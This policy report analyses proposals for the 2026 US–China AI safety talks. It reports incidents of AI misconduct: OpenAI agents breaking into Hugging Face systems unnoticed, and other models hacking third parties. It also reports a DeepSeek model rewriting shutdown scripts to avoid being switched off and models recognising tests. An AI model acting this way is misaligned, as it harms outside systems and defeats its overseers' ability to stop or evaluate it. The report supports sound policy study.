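# Policy proposals for the September 2026 US–China AI safety talks

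## The planned talks and the proposals written for them

In September 2026 the United States and China were preparing their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) safety in more than two years. Officials were considering a meeting around the middle of the month, shortly before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington on 24 September. The subject was frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the damage they could do if criminals used them or if they acted in ways nobody had ordered. Think tanks, journalists and a former diplomat published advice on how to run the meeting. They were writing after an earlier attempt at talks had achieved little, and they disagreed, sometimes even about the meeting's purpose.

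### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. Afterwards, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. But the delegations issued no joint statement and began no joint project, and their governments never held a second round.

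The usual explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) gives much the same explanation.

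The list of participants complicates this a little. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, so it was not a delegation of engineers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other side, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies with technical staff. Geopolitechs puts more weight on the two sides' different purposes. Chinese officials seem to have treated the dialogue much like earlier climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. During the talks, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chips. If that account is right, more engineers on the Chinese side would have solved only part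 of the problem.

President Joe Biden and Xi met for the last time in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. According to Geopolitechs, the White House announced that they had agreed humans must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The research group Concordia AI, in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. Singer, by contrast, writes that Geneva brought no meaningful progress. They differ on how much a one-sentence agreement is worth when it commits both governments to a principle but gives neither a way to check the other's compliance.

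After that, the official talks stopped. Within hours of returning to the presidency in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that had required AI developers to share safety-test results with the government before releasing a model, according to the news site Domino Theory. When the two governments did discuss AI, they mostly argued about chips and computing power.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

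By the spring of 2026, officials in both countries had new reasons to talk. Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Chinese researchers were also taking extreme risks more seriously than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his company's.

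During Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state" actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups, Lawder reported for Reuters. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then.

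Bessent described a narrow purpose for the dialogue, while China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the dialogue existed and left its scope open. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider purpose, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would check the brakes before setting off. Bessent also said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest.

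They did not begin by then. On 21 July, news outlets carried a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit. Bessent would lead for the United States, but the governments had yet to settle the dates, place, agenda and other participants. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, added that China now wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. This is close to what the United States had wanted at Geneva in 2024, although it had now put its Treasury secretary in charge.

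The two sides also had not agreed on terminology. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Frontier models are hard to define because the models that are "most capable at a given time" keep changing. Any rule for them has to set a threshold for this year and say who will update it next year.

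The July reports and the later debate also refer to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of their models this way, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so a safety agreement that works by restricting access to a company's servers does not affect those copies. Both governments were uneasy about open-weight models in July, for different reasons. American officials were considering whether to limit US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese authorities were discussing whether to limit foreigners' access to the most capable Chinese models.

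### The breach at Hugging Face

Also on 21 July, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed the incident that most of the September proposals mention. It involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for example by running code or using websites. Between 11 and 13 July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the tasks in a test. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Reuters journalist Chen (2026) later reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that there were nearly 700 agents.

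Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company detected suspicious activity inside its systems on 19 July, six days after the breach had ended. On 20 July it concluded that the activity was probably connected with Hugging Face, told Hugging Face, and took its first steps to contain the agents. It informed the public the next day.

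For four days, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know who was running them. For most of that time, OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know either. Both companies are based in the United States, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, quickly said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Those four days could have gone worse if the agents had broken into a Chinese bank. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she helps to run the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), had warned that governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack.

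That step is an extrapolation, though, and the proposals do not always present it as one. Khalid (2026) points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that the incident involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. It is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own agents for days, but weaker evidence of how two rival governments would behave in the same position, because neither government had to explain anything to the other.

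Reuters reported in September that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring. Anthropic disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked third parties. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

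### What Reuters reported about the agenda

On 4 September Chen published the first details of what the talks might cover. American officials wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had also floated the idea that AI laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Finally, they wanted to raise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The American complaint was that Chinese companies had distilled proprietary US models without permission. Khalid and others later treated these three topics as the agenda.

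The three reported agenda items were all things the Americans wanted to raise, and Chen learned of them from one anonymous source. The same source mentioned American worries about a future Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. Chen could report only two things about the Chinese side: officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks in preparatory meetings, and they saw the talks as a major result for the leaders' summit. Chen's sources also warned that the agenda and the list of participants could still change.

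Bessent was still to lead the American delegation. The most likely leader of the Chinese delegation was Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart. Chen's second source named an alternative, Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The choice mattered because Ding coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors, while He Lifeng handles economic diplomacy with Bessent. The two countries' top science officials, Michael Kratsios of the White House and the Chinese minister Yin Hejun, might also attend.

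It was unclear whether any of them would meet in September. A Treasury spokesperson told Chen that the two sides "may meet in October". By 7 September, a White House official had said that no AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month, according to a later version of Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The next day, Bishop (2026) doubted in *August trade data; Capital boost for state financial firms* that anything "structured and authoritative" would happen before Xi arrived. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend. Bessent and He met on 20 September and discussed both AI and trade, according to Lawder and Slodkowski's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026).

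The proposals were therefore written without knowledge of the meeting's date, agenda or Chinese leader. Some allowed for this. The Center for American Progress, for example, mentioned the White House denial.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as those in Geneva. Track 1.5 talks mix officials acting in a private capacity with outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only experts from outside government. The unofficial talks continued while there were no Track 1 talks on AI. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen of these unofficial discussions since 2023, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

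They were also contributing to the official preparations. In the last days of August, a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing discussed AI guardrails. Its participants included Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals, one of Chen's sources said. People in these circles have more recent practice discussing AI risk across the Pacific than most serving officials, but they have not had to get two governments to approve a text. This difference in experience shows throughout the advice.

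### Six proposals

*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to measure that difference. Its author, Jay Kimmel, is a former US diplomat who did the research as a fellow at GovAI, a research organisation. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, put forward a draft framework for a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue, written with an AI system. The most detailed institutional design came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, sets out a standing body with four functions. The table compares these three proposals with the texts by Khalid, Thorbecke and the Center for American Progress (CAP). Most of the texts do not name their audience, so the column on readers is inferred from what each text asks for and where it appeared.

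| Author | Outlet | Date | Intended reader | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimmel | ChinaTalk | September 2026 | Negotiators, and AI safety specialists who want to influence them | Start with a working group on one or two manageable subjects, such as chemical and biological threats |
| Bishop | Sinocism | September 2026 | Subscribers who follow Chinese policy | Set up a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue |
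| Khalid | Foreign Policy in Focus | 14 September 2026 | US policymakers and their critics | Agree on rules of conduct, and do not let distillation set the tone |
| Thorbecke | Bloomberg Opinion | September 2026 (reprinted on the 10th) | General and business readers | Let each side see what the other fears and is doing about it, without a package deal |
| Center for American Progress | Its own website | September 2026 | The US government | Discuss how to moderate the speed of frontier development, with five specific results to aim for |
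| Godek and Elmgren | IAPS website | September 2026 | US and Chinese officials | Create a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents |

These texts differ in kind and in how much evidence they can offer. Kimmel's is the only one with new data, from a survey in which 13 experts rated 12 possible subjects for the talks. Seven were former US government officials and six came from Track 2 and AI safety work. Kimmel found them through professional connections and referrals, and a sample like that can suggest where experienced people disagree but can't establish how common each opinion is. None of the former officials had represented China in negotiations.

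The two think-tank reports rely on the public record. Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent, mainly a US–China agreement on military safety at sea. This precedent is fair evidence that the two governments can maintain a narrow channel of communication, but weaker evidence that such a channel would work for software. CAP does advocacy as well as research, and it openly criticises the Trump administration in its report. Readers can check the report's account of events against other sources. Its five recommendations are judgments about what might work, and CAP concedes that nobody knew how either government would respond to them.

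Khalid's essay and Thorbecke's column are arguments, so their strength depends on their reasoning. Khalid relies on news stories that anyone can look up, and Thorbecke takes figures on Chinese safety research from Concordia AI. Either writer could have every fact right and still be wrong about what negotiators should do.

Bishop's draft framework can show whether the parts of an institution would fit together, but it isn't evidence that either government would accept them. An AI system helped draft it, which is a reason to check any precedents in it against other sources. In *Deflation over for now; MOFCOM responds to US distillation advisory*, Bishop (2026) wrote that the best outcome to hope for from the presidents was perhaps that both countries would assign competent and relevant people to the dialogue.

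None of the six came from a Chinese institution, but Chinese scholars were also publishing advice, some of which Concordia AI collected around the May summit. Xiao Qian thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects where the risks were plainly shared, such as methods for testing models and ways to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out the practical details. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods, provided the United States did not write the rules alone.

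By September, Tsinghua had become more pessimistic about the talks. An article of 3 September from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao's centre, described tit-for-tat measures that could undermine the dialogue before it started. American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had then banned its staff from using Claude. Chen Xia, a Shandong columnist cited by Asia Times, expected the talks to yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no progress on the chips and technology that China most wanted.

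## Deciding what the talks should achieve

Chen Xia expected the talks to produce "toothless" clauses. Such clauses would be a failure if the talks were meant to restrain either country's AI companies, but would matter much less if the purpose was for each government to learn what worried the other. Thorbecke's column in Bloomberg Opinion defends the second purpose.

### Thorbecke's case for visibility

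The column first appeared between 7 and 10 September. Thorbecke mentions a proposal OpenAI's chief scientist made "on Sunday", which was the 6th, and the website Jewish World Review reprinted the column on the 10th.

She wants each government to have enough "visibility" into what the other fears from AI and is doing about it "to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration". She does not ask the governments to trust each other, which she thinks is unrealistic. She also rejects a package deal in which one side promises safety measures and the other offers lower tariffs or access to chips in return. She argues that the risks cross borders whatever happens to trade, so neither government should be able to withhold safety measures to win concessions.

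She says Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but doubt American motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a July speech, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Americans therefore have to persuade Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not a way of holding China back.

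Thorbecke also calls on Chinese developers to improve their basic safety practices, and on Silicon Valley to tone down its warnings of doom if it does not intend to act on them. She quotes Delangue of Hugging Face, who wrote after the July breach that AI needed "100x more transparency". But Delangue was talking about companies telling the public what had happened, not governments briefing each other in private.

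### Whether suspicion drives the race

The column assumes that a government that knows nothing about its rival's safety work will believe there is none, and will neglect its own so as not to fall behind. It concludes that the two governments would race less if each could see what the other was doing.

Thorbecke takes the first step in this chain from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leaders without any information about the other side's testing "will understandably assume the worst". In his broader argument, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", he expects each country to reduce the risks because its own national security requires it, whatever the other country does. He thinks each will make the most important decisions at home,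 based on "national (and political) self-interest". Talks can help each side learn better ways to make AI safe and become more aware of the other's practices. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

There is some tension between the idea that self-interest leads governments to work on safety and the idea that fear of a reckless rival makes them cut corners. If self-interest is enough regardless of what the rival does, suspicion does little harm and removing it does little good. The two ideas are compatible only if a government wants its own models to be safe but also wants to avoid coming second. Information about the rival could then change a close decision. Sheehan claims an effect of about that size, saying that awareness can reduce "some" of the dangerous race dynamics. Thorbecke's closing image of two countries "racing in the dark toward a cliff" suggests a much larger one.

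The chain also treats the two governments' suspicions as the same, but they seem to differ. Many Americans suspect China of neglecting safety, while Thorbecke reports a Chinese suspicion that Americans use safety as a pretext. A briefing on how OpenAI tests its models would not ease the Chinese suspicion. A year without new trade restrictions in the name of safety might, but some of the people advising Washington want the opposite. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls. His recommendation strongly supports Yuyuan Tantian's warning.

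A further difficulty is that companies do most of the racing. Thorbecke herself notes that American executives say China leaves them no choice, but that since ChatGPT appeared, the fiercest pressure on them seems to have come from one another. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic would still hurry even if the two governments were perfectly informed about each other. Visibility is hard to arrange even between these two companies, which are in the same country and under the same laws. They nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, which were already public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

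Some leaders also want to win the AI race for the advantages it would bring. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Trump wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this has a reason to hurry even if he is convinced that Chinese laboratories are careful.

Chinese scholars have described the causes in the reverse order. In a text from Tsinghua CISS, they write that talk of a "race" feeds mistrust and makes speed the priority, which reduces transparency and makes sharing information politically sensitive. Both accounts could be true, with secrecy and the race reinforcing each other. In that case, a few briefings might help for a while, but the competition would keep pushing both sides back towards secrecy.

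Thorbecke's own narrower wording, that suspicion serves as an *excuse*, holds up best. Excuses matter in domestic politics, where Sheehan expects the important decisions to be made. He describes how China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. An American legislator who knows this can answer colleagues who say that any safety rule would hand the race to China. This benefit is real but modest, and it doesn't depend entirely on official talks, because anyone can read China's published regulations.

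### What officials could learn without inspections

Neither Thorbecke nor Sheehan asks for inspections, so each government would have to rely on what the other chose to tell it. Sheehan makes a good case that a government could still learn how well the other understands a risk. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans can't simply believe them, but over several conversations they can often tell whether the officials have thought hard about the problem. The Americans would remain as doubtful as before about Chinese intentions.

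This is plausible because expertise is harder to fake than goodwill. Suppose an American asks how Chinese laboratories deal with models that recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. People who have run such tests will have encountered this problem and will have something specific to say about it, while people who have only read a briefing paper probably won't.

The method requires someone at the talks who can tell a good answer from a rehearsed one. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the Washington think tank R Street just before the May summit, raised this concern when it objected to putting the Treasury secretary in charge, arguing that setting technical norms for AI safety is not the Treasury's job. Even a skilled listener would learn only about the other side's officials, who may understand a risk thoroughly but have no power over the company that creates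 it.

Governments also can't share what they don't know, and in both countries they depend on companies being able to see what their own AI systems are doing. In July, OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had broken into another company, and no American official could have told Beijing about it during that time. The German Marshall Fund lists later cases in which models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

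Independent testing can provide more reliable information than conversation, and at least one Chinese company has paid for it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published about two months after the September talks, covers a model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. DeepSeek commissioned the work at a price fixed in advance but had no say in the test design or the conclusions. The testers examined five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

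In the tests, the model avoided being switched off by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Attempts to get around the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of recognising that kind of test. The testers worked only through the interface that customers use, so they could not see how DeepSeek trains its models or what it has not yet released.

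Still, this is a much better basis for judgment than an official's assurance, and a Chinese organisation produced it without any treaty. It also shows how visibility could backfire. Testers have to measure a model's capabilities to judge how dangerous it is, and they usually compare it with its rivals. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. This might reassure American officials or encourage them to extend their lead, and it might encourage Chinese officials to close the gap. Thorbecke's argument doesn't rule out these reactions.

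Some Americans value talks as a way to learn about China, including its vulnerabilities. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talks were "how we get visibility into where China is going". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to reveal less.

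Visibility might also confirm each side's worst suspicions about the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe. A Chinese delegate could cite xAI as evidence of American recklessness, and an American delegate could cite DeepSeek as evidence of Chinese recklessness. Being better informed would not give either side a reason to slow down.

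### The figures on Chinese safety work

To show that China takes the risks seriously, Thorbecke relies on Concordia AI's annual report on AI safety in China, released on 14 July according to the group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. She writes that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the counts as about 36 and 57, an increase of 58 percent, so her figure is accurate.

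It compares only two months, and a different pair might give a different percentage. The longer record is more convincing. Concordia AI's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before May 2024 and identified 11 key research groups. By 2026, Concordia AI identified 28. Unless it changed its counting method a great deal, Chinese research on frontier safety has grown several times over in about two years.

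But 20 of the 28 groups are at universities, and their research on controlling AI agents doesn't oblige companies to apply it. In another report, from May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. So the research was growing without a matching improvement in the models.

Less encouragingly, Thorbecke reports that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Even this figure may overstate how much developers disclose, because a developer that published results for one model counts the same as one that published them for all its models.

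SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted models instead and got a far lower number. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and could match published safety results to 31 of them (3.6 percent), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch.

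The two counts are compatible. Concordia AI's covers one recent year, while SemiAnalysis's goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and counts minor and flagship releases equally. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. Because neither count includes American companies, they can't show whether Chinese developers disclose less than their American competitors. At most, the counts show that Chinese companies seldom publish safety results when they launch a model. This supports Thorbecke's view that there is a lot to find out, and her advice that Beijing should demand more from its own industry.

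She also cites the dozen unofficial dialogues since 2023 and wants many more. Their number shows that people were willing to meet, but not whether anything they learned reached the officials who would attend the September talks.

### Other standards of success

Writing for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend an approach close to Sheehan's and credit him for it. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and exchange methods, with no concessions on either side. Their short list of subjects is cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them afterwards. "Red lines" and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

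Brookings cites the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of the decision to use them, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. They negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This is a good example of parallel action, but an easy one, since neither government had to give up anything it wanted. By contrast, testing a frontier model thoroughly can delay its release, which matters to a company under pressure from competitors.

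Sheehan warns that exchanging test methods is risky because working out how to test for a dangerous ability, such as finding new pathogens, can come close to working out how to build it. As a rule of thumb, he favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to rely on their experts' judgment. Where direct technical exchange seems too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

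R Street also favours talking but advises signing nothing, and it supports this with two historical cases. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. R Street argues that an AI agreement could fail in either way, because there is no equivalent of tonnage to count and nobody can tell a research programme that complies from one that cheats.

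R Street discusses two agreements that failed and none that lasted, so its examples can't show how often agreements fail. The biological weapons case is much closer to AI than the naval case, which is an odd fit for an argument about verification. Tonnage could be counted and Japan left openly, so better inspections would not have saved the naval treaty.

It is also a problem for Thorbecke, even though she wants no treaty. If Chinese officials falsely claimed to be testing carefully, and the Americans believed them and slowed down, the United States would be in the position of the countries that kept their promises on biological weapons. The more visibility affects the race, the more a government can gain by lying about its safety work. Sheehan's approach is less exposed to this because each country does only the safety work it would want anyway.

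Kimmel's minimum, which is lower than any of these, is for the two governments to affirm that catastrophic risks from AI need bilateral talks. They came close in May, when both confirmed a dialogue but stated no common purpose for it, so an explicit reference to catastrophic risk would add something. It would also require very little of either government, which could agree to it and then do nothing.

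At the ambitious end, McGuire would like agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, Brookings reports. No outcome in the table below would meet that standard. Each of the four proposals implies a test that an outsider could apply, though none states it.

| Proposal | What would show success | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thorbecke: mutual visibility | Each government can describe the other's main fears and safety measures accurately, and officials stop citing the other's recklessness as a reason to hurry | Delegates exchange general assurances, or safety promises become part of a trade deal |
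| Brookings: regular exchange of practices | The same technical experts meet several times, and an agency or company adopts a test it learned from the other country | The discussion turns to chips, as in Geneva, or there is no second meeting |
| R Street: talk without signing | The governments keep a line open for crises and accept no enforceable limits | They sign a text with binding limits or targets |
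| Kimmel: a shared affirmation | Both governments publicly state that catastrophic AI risks need bilateral talks | They mention AI only in general terms, or publish accounts that conflict |

Observers could check Kimmel's standard on the day of the announcement by reading what each government published. They could check R Street's almost as quickly, although a meeting that achieved nothing would pass most of it. Checking Brookings' would take a year or more, because it depends on the experts coming back. Thorbecke's is the hardest to judge, because even if visibility stopped companies from cutting corners, nobody could be sure that they would otherwise have cut them.

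## Choosing the subjects: Jay Kimmel's survey of experts

If the two presidents made the affirmation that Kimmel wants, their delegations would still need a subject to discuss. His advice on which one to choose is based on his survey of 13 experts.

### Twelve topics, each rated twice

Kimmel gave the experts twelve possible topics and asked them to rate the feasibility and value of each from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between governments would lead to meaningful progress, "given the numerous failure modes of U.S.-China dialogue". Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The seven former US officials had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden; the other six experts were the Track 2 and AI safety specialists.

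Rating subjects for both importance and ease of agreement is more informative than using either rating alone, because the subjects that matter most are often the hardest to agree on. A treaty limiting frontier models might greatly reduce the danger, but Kimmel thought one unlikely in the near term. A negotiator who considered only importance might start with the subjects least likely to be agreed, while choosing only easy subjects could fill a communiqué with promises that do little to reduce the danger.

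Some of the twelve topics came from news coverage of the dialogue announced in May. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues had suggested others in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, and set aside anything that seemed too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

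They ended with four recommendations, each for a different group of people:

- The two governments should discuss national security subjects, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them away from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.
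- International industry groups should talk to Chinese companies, particularly about content provenance, which means ways of showing where a text or picture came from.
- Track 2 dialogues should include new approaches to safety and governance, especially those on which American and Chinese views may already overlap.

This method finds subjects that both countries already write about in similar terms. It doesn't show whether officials would act on them, since a government can endorse "robustness" in a policy document without committing to do anything. The method also affects how to read the survey, because Kimmel drew part of his list from a paper that had already removed the most contentious subjects. His respondents were therefore rating a fairly uncontentious selection, and the former officials still thought most of it unpromising.

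### What the experts answered

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

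Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value. The first was the danger that current or near-future models could help someone carry out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNe) attacks. The others were biosecurity controls on models, risks specific to non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The table shows these alongside the former officials' judgments for the five topics Kimmel discusses by name.

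| Topic | Former officials' feasibility rating | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRNe threats | 50 percent or less | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | 50 percent or less | Yes |
| Risks from non-state actors | 50 percent or less | Yes |
| Nuclear risk | Above 50 percent | Yes |
| Fixing flaws in open-source software | Above 50 percent | No |

So the people with negotiating experience rated three of the four leading topics at 50 percent or less. Those three must rank high because of their ratings for value, the optimism of the Track 2 group, or both. Nuclear risk is the only one of the five that did well in both columns, yet Kimmel recommends starting with CBRNe.

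The two nuclear subjects are easy to confuse. "Nuclear risk" in the survey refers to the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons that governments already have. The N in CBRNe concerns people who don't have such weapons and might get help from a model in acquiring them.

Kimmel thinks CBRNe threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors belong together because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align on them. For example, biologists can test whether a model gives a novice useful help in growing a pathogen, and neither government gains if a terrorist gets that help.

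The three topics also overlap a lot. A terrorist who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is both a biological threat and a non-state actor, and the safeguard that should stop the chatbot from answering is a biosecurity control. An expert who worries about this case will probably rate all three topics highly. The overlap makes it practical for a single working group to cover them, but it also means that their high scores are closer to one finding than to three.

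That finding has support from people who disagree about much else. McGuire, who expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, accepts that a biological weapon made with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. Bessent gave non-state actors as the reason for the dialogue in May. Negotiators could start from a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, which resulted from a Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

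Newer policy documents suggest the same. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), almost no government disputes that a capable model could help a terrorist design a pathogen. The article names three other concerns that recur across countries: cyberattacks, mass manipulation and systems that their operators can't control. It also promotes a proposal for a global compact, so its author has a reason to stress agreement.

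Cyberattacks appear on that list and on the short list from Brookings, and they were the first item the Americans reportedly wanted to raise in September. Kimmel's four leading subjects include cyberattacks only when the attackers are non-state actors. A likely reason is that governments also use cyberattacks against each other, so their interests align much less on cyberattacks than on pathogens.

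The former officials' two favourite subjects also have problems. The governments have already agreed on the principle for nuclear risk, and that success may not transfer to other subjects. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he can think of no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. A second round on nuclear weapons would have to deal with practical details, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed in May, and nobody knows whether the governments would agree on those as easily.

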